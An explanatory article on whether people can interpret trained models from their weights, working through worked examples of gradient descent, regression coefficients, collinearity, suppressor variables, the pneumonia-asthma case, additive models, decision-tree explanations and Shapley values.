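# Can people work out the internal logic of a trained model from its weights?

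## What does it mean to call an explanation of weights guesswork?

A machine-learned model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. People choose the general form of the function and collect examples of what it should do. A training procedure then automatically adjusts the weights until the function's outputs come close to the examples. A small statistical model may have five weights, and a large language model has billions.

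Interpretability is the effort to explain trained models, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover the internal steps of a neural network. One objection to both is that no person picked the weights, so any human account of why they have the values they do is guesswork. Whether this is right depends on the kind of model and on what the account is supposed to explain.

### How training sets a weight

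Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and predicts how many minutes a delivery will take by multiplying *w* by the distance in kilometres. If *w* starts at 3 and the first example is a 2 km delivery that took 10 minutes, the model predicts 6 minutes. This is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, calculates how the error would change if the weight moved slightly. Here the slope of the squared error is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so a larger *w* would give a smaller error, and the procedure increases *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size. If this fraction, called the learning rate, is 0.05, the new weight is 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8. The model's output for the same delivery is now 7.6, and the squared error has dropped to 5.76. A second update takes *w* to 4.28, and further updates bring it closer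 to 5.

The statement "*w* is 5 because the delivery took five minutes per kilometre" is not a guess, even though no person chose the 5. So an explanation of weights isn't guesswork just because no one designed them. Explaining weights gets harder in larger models, because gradient descent updates every weight at once, and the slope for each one depends on the current values of the others.

A trained network's weights also depend on chance. Training usually starts from random weights, and a number called the seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram (2024) trained a small network on the same task several times and got a different network each time.

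### What the three kinds of model store

A fitted statistical model, such as a linear regression, stores coefficients. For the deliveries, it might store 4, 5 and 3, so the predicted time would be 4 minutes, plus 5 minutes for each kilometre and 3 for each parcel. A formula gives the best coefficients for an ordinary linear regression directly, without gradual descent.

A decision tree stores questions with thresholds. The first might be "Is the distance more than 3.5 km?", and a "yes" might lead to "Are there more than two parcels?" Each branch ends in a prediction, such as a delivery time of 31 minutes. At each step, training usually tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates slow deliveries from fast ones.

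A neural network stores layers of weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, adds one more weight called a bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3 turns the inputs 4 and 1 into a total of 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, so it passes on 4. For the inputs 1 and 2, the total is 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, so it passes on 0. The value a unit passes on for a particular input is its activation. Unlike weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input. Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one linear regression, with a single coefficient for each input.

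People generally expect these kinds of model to differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. Nautilus describes a chart that David Gunning, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, showed at a conference. It ranked deep neural networks as the least understandable and decision trees as the most.

### The claim at its strongest

Nobody can ask a designer what a particular weight in a neural network is for, because gradient descent carved all of the details into the network and "no person did it", as Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*. There are also too many weights to examine one by one. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus that to claim some understanding of one network "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". So anyone explaining a network has to summarise, and a summary can sound right while having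 little to do with the weights.

There is evidence that some explanations of a network don't depend on its weights. Several popular methods explain a network's output by marking the parts of the input that mattered most to it. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, applied such methods to networks with random weights and got explanations that were visually and quantitatively similar to those for trained networks. An explanation that is the same whether or not the network has learned anything can hardly describe what it learned. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that for one method, integrated gradients, the similarity came from two choices in the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the output, and they had included pixels whose score was zero by construction.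 When Sundararajan and Taly corrected both, the scores for the random and trained networks were uncorrelated. This answers the criticism for integrated gradients, but the more general concern remains that a convincing appearance is no evidence that an explanation depends on the weights.

Wolfram goes further than Gyges. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. He argues that one can likewise trace every step of a trained system but should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of it.

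Part of Wolfram's case rests on a toy system, a grid of cells that each follow one of two simple rules, in which a pattern had to survive for exactly 50 steps. His search procedure switched the rule of one cell at random and kept the change unless it made things worse. It succeeded, and different random sequences led to different solutions, most of which seemed merely to "happen to work". There was also a simple solution, which a person could build by placing a single instance of the second rule in the right spot, but the search would not normally find it. This supports the claim, because it means that training can land on another solution even when an understandable one exists. It is less clear that the other solutions have no mechanism. Wolfram's evidence for that is mostly that pictures of them look complicated, and his search made random changes, whereas gradient descent follows a slope.

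Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* reports a similar doubt from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. He said in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, though they might get some interesting clues.

None of these people argues that every account of every trained model is guesswork. Wolfram allows for "pockets" in which a simpler description holds. Gyges writes that people understand finished networks by "making educated guesses, following hunches" and occasionally by reverse engineering, and lists a few mechanisms that researchers have reverse-engineered. They are all writing about neural networks and similar systems, not regressions or decision trees.

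### The weights are in plain view

A company's chatbot is a "black box" to a customer who sends it text and gets text back, because its inside is hidden from them, but the term does not fit a model whose weights you hold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers with the weights know every number exactly and can compute the output for any input, repeat an experiment perfectly and alter any part of the network at any moment. *Visualizing Weights*, in the online journal Distill, remarks that neuroscientists might value such access highly, but that researchers with this access seldom look at weights beyond a network's first layer.

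In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that people understand the training code, which can take under 100 lines, but not the millions of weights it produces.

Some of the disappointment may come from looking for the wrong thing. Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, argued in Communications of the ACM that a neural network is a white box, and that people merely fail to force its contents into familiar concepts. Hill was answering the computer scientist Matt Welsh, who had written that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". A person might say that a dog has a wet nose, ears and fur, but a network that recognises dogs need not contain a unit for "wet nose". People themselves may recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head without being able to say so.

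Hill is right that failing to find human concepts in a network does not prove that its workings can't be understood. But her claim that "we know exactly how deep learning works" is true only of the arithmetic. Someone can know every multiplication a network performs and still not know which photographs of dogs it will get wrong.

### Three questions in one

People who ask "Why are the weights what they are?" may want to know different things. Some want to know what function the model computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. Others want to know the steps it takes to get from input to output. Still others want to know why training produced these values and not others.

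Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the first two questions from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, and why, from the algorithm it uses, and both from the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. The question about training concerns the model's history. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which argues for a science of how models develop, complain that most mechanistic interpretability research studies which computations a model performs and neglects why they developed.

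A model with two weights is enough to show how the questions differ. The model multiplies its input by *a* and then multiplies the result by *b*. Suppose the correct output in the training data is 6 when the input is 1, and training ends with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3.

The model computes six times its input, which is a complete description of its output for every input. It does this by doubling the input and then tripling the result. A model with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 computes the same function by different steps, so for an input of 1, its intermediate value is 3 instead of 2.

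The starting point determines why the weights end at 2 and 3, since any two numbers whose product is 6 fit the data perfectly, including 1 and 6 or −2 and −3. Gradient descent in very small steps from *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 ends near 2.16 and 2.77, and from *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 it ends at the same two numbers swapped. No one can recover the starting point from the finished weights, because different starts can lead to the same result. Runs that begin at 0 and 2.24 or at 1 and 2.45 both end at 2 and 3 (to within rounding).

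So a person can know everything about what this model does, and how, without knowing why training produced these values. Even if nobody can say why this weight is 2, it doesn't follow that nobody can say what the model does, and calling the explanation guesswork makes it easy to confuse the two.

Part of even the historical question is easy to answer. The product is 6 because of the data, and the start affects only how it is divided between *a* and *b*. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who study a phenomenon across many seeds similarly, and often without saying so, treat the details that vary from seed to seed as noise and try to explain only what remains.

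Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* that it is hard to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis" without knowing a model's training history. Her reason is that a structure in the finished model may be left over from early training, as the human tailbone is left over from ancestors with tails. She grants that some simple claims need no history, such as the claim that a certain unit activates when a certain property is present.

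### When a guess becomes an inference

An explanation is an inference rather than a guess if we can draw a prediction from it that could fail. "Each extra kilometre adds five minutes" is an inference about the delivery model. If it is right, increasing the distance from 4 to 5 km with the same number of parcels will raise the output by exactly 5. If the output rises by 2, the explanation is wrong. "The model has a feel for how the city works" is a guess, because no output could count against it.

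Whether an explanation is guesswork doesn't depend on how somebody arrived at it. Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticises the field for relying too much on intuition, yet encourages researchers to start from intuitions, provided they turn them into clear hypotheses and test them. The "educated guesses" and "hunches" that Gyges describes are therefore a problem only if researchers don't go on to test them.

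Biderman and colleagues say an explanation of a neural network should predict when the model will handle new kinds of input, when it will fail, and which interventions would change its behaviour. If a researcher is right that a unit detects vertical edges, for example, the unit should activate for vertical bars the researcher has not tried and stay inactive for horizontal ones, and changing its activation should alter the output in a way the researcher can predict.

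Such predictions do fail. 3Blue1Brown, a series of animated mathematics lessons, presents a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The natural prediction was that units in its second layer would detect small edges, which later layers could assemble into loops and lines. Displaying those units' weights as images was enough to show that this was wrong, because the images contained "strange blobby shapes" instead.

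We can test claims about training the same way. If *a* ended up smaller than *b* because it started smaller, then swapping their starting values should swap their final values, which anyone can check by rerunning the two-weight model.

Passing a test is weak evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation would have passed too. In the two-weight model, the outputs alone can't show whether the model doubles and then triples its input or triples and then doubles it, but checking the intermediate value once can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate activations.

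## What do the coefficients of a fitted statistical model say?

In the two-weight model, the final weights depended on where training started. In an ordinary linear regression, they depend only on the data, so we can explain exactly why training produced them.

### Why a coefficient has its value

Suppose a company has records of four deliveries:

| Distance (km) | Parcels | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
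| 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 3 | 33 |

Least squares, the usual way to fit a linear regression, chooses the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. To write the solution down, put the inputs in a matrix *X*, with one row for each delivery, one column for each input and a column of ones for the constant. Put the delivery times in a list *y*. The coefficients *b* are then

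*b* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

where *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ is the matrix counterpart of dividing.

Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, derives the formula from the condition *X*ᵀ(*y* − *Xb*) = 0. It means that the remaining errors have no linear relation to any input, because if they had one, adjusting that input's coefficient would reduce them further. For the four deliveries, the condition amounts to three equations for the constant *c*, the minutes per kilometre *k* and the minutes per parcel *p*:

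4*c* + 10*k* + 8*p* = 90

10*c* + 30*k* + 24*p* = 262

8*c* + 24*k* + 20*p* = 212

The only solution is *c* = 4, *k* = 5 and *p* = 3.

The formula also shows how much each delivery contributes to a coefficient. Here *k* is −0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 17 − 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 33 = 5. If the first delivery had taken 14 minutes instead of 12, *k* would have been 4. Anyone can therefore fully explain why *k* is 5 and check the explanation by arithmetic, although the explanation takes the delivery times as given.

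The solution is unique if no column of *X* is a combination of the other columns. If every delivery had as many parcels as kilometres, coefficients of 5 and 3, 8 and 0, or 1 and 7 would fit equally well, because the data would determine only their sum. When the solution is unique, gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point.

Logistic regression predicts yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a delivery will be late. It multiplies inputs by coefficients and adds them up in the same way, but treats the total as the log odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A total of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a total of 1 to 73%. Training usually looks for the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. No formula gives them directly, so a computer approaches them step by step, but they satisfy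 almost the same condition as before:

*X*ᵀ(*y* − *π*) = 0

Here *y* contains a 1 for each late delivery and a 0 for each punctual one, and *π* contains the predicted probabilities of lateness. If one input is whether it rained, the condition requires the predicted probabilities for deliveries on rainy days to add up to the number of those deliveries that were late.

These coefficients have unique finite values if the columns meet the same condition and the two outcomes overlap to some extent. If every delivery over 3 km was late and every shorter one was on time, a larger coefficient for distance would always fit better, so no finite value would be best. A penalty on large coefficients, as in ridge regression, solves both problems, but the coefficients then depend partly on the chosen strength of the penalty.

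### What remains of an input after removing the others

A regression of the four delivery times on distance alone gives 7.4 minutes per kilometre instead of 5. The longer-distance deliveries also had more parcels, so the distance coefficient includes some of the time that the parcels took.

The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem describes how a regression with several inputs separates them. To get the coefficient for distance, we first predict distance from the number of parcels. The predictions are the average distances, 1.5 km for deliveries with one parcel and 3.5 km for deliveries with three. Subtracting them from the actual distances leaves −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 km, which is how much longer or shorter each trip was than average for its number of parcels. Regressing the delivery times on these remainders gives a slope of 5, the same as the coefficient for distance in the full regression. *A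 First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the other inputs must be removed from distance but need not be removed from the delivery times.

According to *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020), the theorem is a fact of linear algebra that holds regardless of how the data arose, and statisticians have known it since 1907.

So the coefficient of 5 for distance depends on which other inputs are in the model. The 7.4 isn't a mistake, and someone who doesn't know the number of parcels will make better predictions with it than with 5.

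Adding an input to a regression can even change another input's coefficient from zero to nonzero. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses an example in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died, so a regression on treatment alone gives a coefficient of zero. But 56% of one sex and 40% of the other died, and one sex received the treatment more often, so the treatment coefficient is no longer zero when the regression includes sex.

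### Two inputs that are almost the same

The theorem also explains why coefficients can have absurd signs. Suppose the company records each distance twice, from a map and from the van's odometer. The map distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4 km, the odometer shows 1.1, 1.9, 2.9 and 4.1 km, and the deliveries take 10, 15, 20 and 26 minutes. Least squares gives 2.8 minutes per map kilometre and 2.5 per odometer kilometre.

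If the last delivery had taken 24 minutes instead of 26, the coefficients would have been 7.2 and −2.5. The negative coefficient would make it look as though driving further by the odometer saves time. Yet the two models make similar predictions. For a delivery of 3 km by both measures, the first predicts 20.4 minutes and the second 19.6.

Once we remove the map distance from the odometer distance, only 0.1 km in either direction remains. The odometer coefficient depends on how the minutes vary with these small remainders, so a small change in the times changes it a lot. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. The sum of the two coefficients is much more stable, at 5.3 in the first model and 4.7 in the second, so "each kilometre adds about five minutes" is a sound reading of both. Collinearity shows up in the standard error, the usual measure of a coefficient's uncertainty, which grows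 as the remainders shrink.

### A large weight for a channel with no signal

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a problem that would remain even with unlimited data. Brain researchers often fit a linear model that predicts what a person is doing from many sensors. The sensors with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that pick up the relevant brain activity.

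In the simplest example, channel 1 records the signal of interest plus noise, such as a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the noise. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Channel 2 contains no signal, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as channel 1's.

We can use the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem to see where the −1 comes from. Suppose the signal and the noise are independent, each with variance 1. The best linear prediction of channel 2 from channel 1 is then half of channel 1. Subtracting it from channel 2 leaves half the noise minus half the signal. Channel 2 by itself is independent of the signal, but this remainder is negatively correlated with it, and regressing the signal on the remainder gives a slope of exactly −1.

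Haufe and colleagues prove that one can convert such weights into a "pattern", which shows how strongly each channel reflects the signal that the model extracts. With a single output, this only requires multiplying the weights by the channels' covariance matrix (and rescaling, which isn't necessary here). Channel 1 has a variance of 2, channel 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share the noise. The matrix is therefore [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and the pattern is:

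channel 1: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

channel 2: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The pattern (1, 0) correctly shows that the whole signal is in channel 1. The weights are proportional to the pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of real brain recordings.

A channel without signal can get the largest weight. In another of their examples, channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition the model should detect, and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. The best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. A surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

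Patterns also have a weakness, because they can highlight areas of an image that the model ignores completely. They depend on the weights only through the model's predictions, so two models that predict alike have similar patterns even if they use different inputs. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) demonstrates this by forcing the weights to be zero in large areas of the images, with very different areas for different models. The models' average errors stayed within 6% of the unrestricted model's, and the patterns looked much the same.

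I think the weights and the pattern provide different information. If the sensor for channel 2 breaks and always reads 0, the model's output will be the signal plus the noise, just as the weights 1 and −1 imply. The weights correctly describe what the model does with its inputs, but they are a poor guide to where the signal is. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that examples like this refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. This conclusion holds for someone who wants to learn about the brain from the model, but not for someone who only wants to know how the model computes its output.

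Non-linear models have the same problem. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) constructed a task with three inputs. The third is pure noise, which the best model uses to cancel noise in the other two. They tried three popular explanation methods, LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients, which approximate a complicated model with a linear one near a single data point. All three gave the noise input substantial importance. A method that also accounts for how the inputs vary together, as the pattern does, gave it almost none.

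### One regression, several kinds of effect

People often want to use a coefficient to answer a causal question, such as how much longer a delivery would take if the customer lived a kilometre further away. For the four deliveries in the first table, the answer could be 5 minutes or 7.4. It is 5 if distance has no influence on the number of parcels. But if customers order more at once because they live further away, each extra kilometre also brings 0.8 extra parcels at 3 minutes each, and the total is 5 + 2.4 = 7.4. The table would be the same in both cases, so the right answer can't be calculated from the table alone.

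Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of interpreting all the coefficients of one regression in the same way. The name refers to medical papers, which often list the coefficients in Table 2. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke, with smoking and age as additional inputs. They assume that age influences smoking, that age and smoking influence the chance of infection, and that age, smoking and infection all influence the risk of a stroke.

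Under these assumptions, the coefficient for HIV represents the whole effect of an infection. The coefficient for smoking represents only the part of smoking's effect that doesn't pass through HIV, and the coefficient for age leaves out any effect that passes through smoking or HIV. A reader who compares the three numbers to see which factor matters most is comparing different kinds of quantity.

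If an unmeasured factor influences both smoking and strokes, the coefficients for smoking and age no longer represent even the partial effects. The coefficient for HIV is still right, because the regression holds smoking and age constant.

Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting a separate model for each question. In their first scenario, the model for HIV would include all three inputs, the one for smoking would leave out HIV, and the one for age would include only age. They would also accept a single table if it stated which kind of effect each number represents. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, is stricter and calls the coefficients for the additional inputs "not worth reporting" in a study of one cause.

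### Why asthma seemed to protect people

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large 1990s research project that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative coefficient.

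The condition for logistic regression explains this coefficient. The predicted deaths among asthmatics had to add up to the actual number, and a model without the asthma input would have predicted too many.

The researchers asked the doctors on the project why so few asthmatics had died, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from AAAS, an American science association. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

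Nobody could have worked out the doctors' explanation from the coefficient, because the 46 inputs in the data that Caruana and colleagues later analysed included age, blood tests and X-ray findings, but nothing about intensive care. The explanation is also a hypothesis, and the paper reports no test of it. It could be tested, though, because it predicts that asthmatics should have no advantage over otherwise similar patients who received the same care.

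The researchers chose logistic regression over a neural network, even though the network was more accurate. On one data set, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The researchers knew several ways to correct how the network handled asthma, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have assigned them a low risk and recommended sending them home.

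Whether the negative coefficient is an error depends on what people use the model for. Caruana (2022) argues in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that such a model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care.

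### Curves instead of coefficients

Logistic regression assumes that every extra unit of an input changes the log odds by the same amount. Body temperature doesn't work like that. In the pneumonia data, the risk was low between 36 and 40 °C and much higher above 40.5 °C. A generalised additive model therefore replaces each coefficient with a curve:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

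E[*y*] is the average outcome the model predicts. For deaths, this is a probability, which *g* converts to log odds. *β*₀ is a constant, and each *f* is a curve that training fits to one input. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary logistic regression. To explain a prediction, one looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the results.

Caruana and colleagues also included terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. One can plot each of these terms as a heat map. They required every term to average zero over the training data. Without this rule, the height of a curve would be arbitrary, because raising one curve by 1 and lowering another by 1 would not change any prediction.

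They fitted this kind of model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, using 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. It had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The differences are small, but on these data the readable model was at least as accurate as the less readable ones they tried.

Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the earlier project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. Such a term is easy to correct by deleting it or redrawing its curve. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the data had no patients in that range, apparently because the records listed every normal heart rate as 0.

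Reading a curve has the same limits as reading a coefficient. Caruana and colleagues warned that adding or removing inputs would change the curves for correlated inputs that stay in the model. The predicted risk in their model jumped at ages 67 and 86. They suggested that retirement might explain the first jump and that different treatment of very old patients might explain the second, but they could not rule out that the model had fitted chance variation. When they used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had over 4,000 terms. They presented only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients.

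Recent work mostly uses a version from Microsoft Research called the explainable boosting machine. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how it is trained. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to one input, subtracts a fraction of the tree's prediction from the remaining errors, and moves on to the next input. It repeats this cycle through all the inputs, which may take as many as ten thousand rounds. The sum of the small trees for each input is that input's curve. Unlike least squares, this method has no formula that gives the result directly. The order of the inputs makes little difference because the fraction subtracted at each step is small.

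The same paper cites tests in which explainable boosting machines predicted about as well as XGBoost, a widely used method that is much harder to read. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) applies explainable boosting machines to physics. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) addresses the uncertainty of the fitted curves, which matters for details like the jumps at 67 and 86. Even a reliable curve may conflict with what experts know. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes these models as accurate and transparent, but cautions that expert knowledge will not necessarily justify their explanations.

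## What does a decision tree say, and where does reading it stop working?

An explainable boosting machine adds up many very small decision trees. A single larger tree looks easier to follow, because each prediction comes from one short series of yes-or-no questions. Anyone with the training data can also redo the calculation that selected each question.

### How a tree grows

Suppose the delivery company wants to predict which deliveries will be late. It has records of 20 deliveries, of which 10 were late.

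The training algorithm often compares all the possible questions using Gini impurity, which for a group is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the classes. For all 20 deliveries, it is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. A group that contains only late deliveries has an impurity of 0. The gain of a question is the impurity of the group before the split minus the average impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by their size.

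| Question | If yes (late / on time) | If no (late / on time) | Average impurity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3.5 km? | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| More than four parcels? | 5 / 0 | 5 / 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Did it rain? | 6 / 4 | 4 / 6 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

For distance, both groups have an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. This question has the largest gain, so the algorithm puts it at the top of the tree and then repeats the process within each group.

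Suppose that, of the 10 long deliveries, all 6 in the rain were late and 2 of the 4 on dry days were. Among these long deliveries, the question about rain lowers the impurity from 0.32 to 0.20, a gain of 0.12, although it was almost useless for all 20 deliveries together. If the company stops splitting here, the tree has three end points, or leaves. It predicts a 20% risk of lateness for short deliveries, 100% for long ones in the rain and 50% for long ones on dry days.

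The algorithm sets the threshold at 3.5 km because that is the midpoint between the closest recorded distances on either side, if those are 3.4 and 3.6 km. Any other threshold between them would produce the same two groups. For numerical outcomes, such as minutes, the algorithm usually reduces the variance within the groups instead of the Gini impurity.

These reasons only explain why a question was the best next step, and the best next step may not be part of the best tree. For example, suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. Asking about either switch alone has a gain of 0, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing either question, even though the two together predict the lamp perfectly.

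### Conditions that a prediction doesn't need

People usually explain a tree's prediction by listing the conditions on the path to its leaf. The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped develop decision trees, wrote that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+". In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) quote this and disagree, because a path can contain conditions that make no difference to the prediction.

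One of their examples is a small tree that predicts from the weather whether somebody will play tennis. On a humid, overcast day, the path consists of "humidity is high" and "outlook is overcast", and the prediction is "play". But the tree predicts "play" for every overcast day, so the humidity doesn't affect this prediction.

A minimal sufficient reason is a set of conditions that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are, but would no longer do so if we removed any condition. To find one, we can drop the conditions on a path one at a time. If the remaining conditions still rule out every path to a different prediction, we leave the dropped condition out. Otherwise, we put it back.

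For example, Izza and colleagues' tree outputs "yes" if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, or if *x*₃ and *x*₄ are both 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the path has a condition on each of the four variables. Every path to "no" requires *x*₃ or *x*₄ to be 0, so *x*₃ = 1 and *x*₄ = 1 are enough to guarantee a "yes", and the conditions on *x*₁ and *x*₂ are unnecessary.

Izza and colleagues looked for unnecessary conditions in trees they had grown on public data sets with two programs. The first, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited it to six questions per path. On average, 32.1% of the paths in its trees had at least one unnecessary condition, and these paths covered 20.1% of all possible inputs. The second program, ITI, grew deeper trees, with figures of 46.9% and 37.7%. The results varied widely between data sets. In the Interpretable AI trees, 80% of the paths for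 classifying mushrooms had an unnecessary condition, but none of the paths for recognising handwritten digits did.

Trees that people chose or designed to be readable have the same problem. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, list 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, each with at least one redundant path. They also found that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant in four trees from algorithms that search for the best small tree as a whole.

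Some redundancy in a decision tree's paths is provably unavoidable. If the correct output is "yes" whenever at least one of ten inputs is 1, a tree has to check the inputs one after another. One of its paths must then contain nine 0s followed by a 1, although the 1 alone is enough to determine the output.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees are not interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. In their example, unnecessary conditions distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. This is a good objection to using the path through the tree as the whole explanation, but a weaker objection to the tree itself. The path correctly lists the steps that lead to the prediction, while a minimal sufficient reason describes what the prediction depends on. Both can be worked out from the tree alone, and removing the redundant conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds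 for each tree from Interpretable AI. However, there may be more than one minimal sufficient reason, and one path of length 10 had 39 of them.

### One wrong record

In the delivery example, the parcels question had almost as large a gain as the distance question. Suppose someone mistakenly recorded one late delivery as 3 km instead of 4. The distance question would then separate 7 late and 2 punctual deliveries from 3 late and 8 punctual ones, and its gain would fall from 0.18 to 0.13. The parcels question would replace it at the top of the tree. Since the parcels question divides the deliveries into groups of 5 and 15 instead of 10 and 10, all later questions could change too.

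We can still explain why the new tree differs from the old one, down to the record responsible. But the order of the questions is weak evidence about what makes deliveries late, because very different trees may predict almost equally well.

In *Bagging Predictors* (1996), Breiman proposed a way to benefit from this instability. His method draws many random samples from the training data, grows a tree on each, and averages the trees' predictions or takes a majority vote. Because the trees differ, some of their errors cancel out. A random forest makes the trees differ more by considering only a random selection of the inputs for each question.

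Boosting fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, as in an explainable boosting machine. But ordinary boosting lets each tree combine several inputs, so the sum of the trees is no longer a set of curves that people can look at one by one.

A forest of 500 trees with six questions per path applies 3,000 questions to a single delivery. Anyone with the data and the seed can still recompute why each question is there. But a question in the 200th boosted tree is there because it reduced the errors left by the first 199, and a reader learns almost nothing about late deliveries from that.

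### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

People who use forests or boosted trees therefore often settle for a summary that gives each input a share of the prediction. A popular choice is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Let *v*(*S*) be the average prediction for someone who knows only the inputs in the set *S*. With *M* inputs in total, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

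where |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. In other words, we reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much revealing *i* changes the average prediction, and average this change over all possible orders.

The small delivery tree predicts a risk of 100% for a long delivery in the rain, while its average prediction is 50%. If we reveal the distance first, the average rises to 80%, because 6 of the 10 long deliveries were in the rain. Revealing the rain then adds the remaining 20 points. If we reveal the rain first, the average rises from 50% to 60%, and the distance then adds 40 points. The Shapley value of distance is therefore (30 + 40) / 2 = 35 points, and that of rain is (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 points. The two values add up to the 50 points between the average and the prediction.

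Older methods credited each input with the changes along the tree's own path, which here would give distance 30 points and rain 20. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) compares this to considering the inputs in only one of their possible orders.

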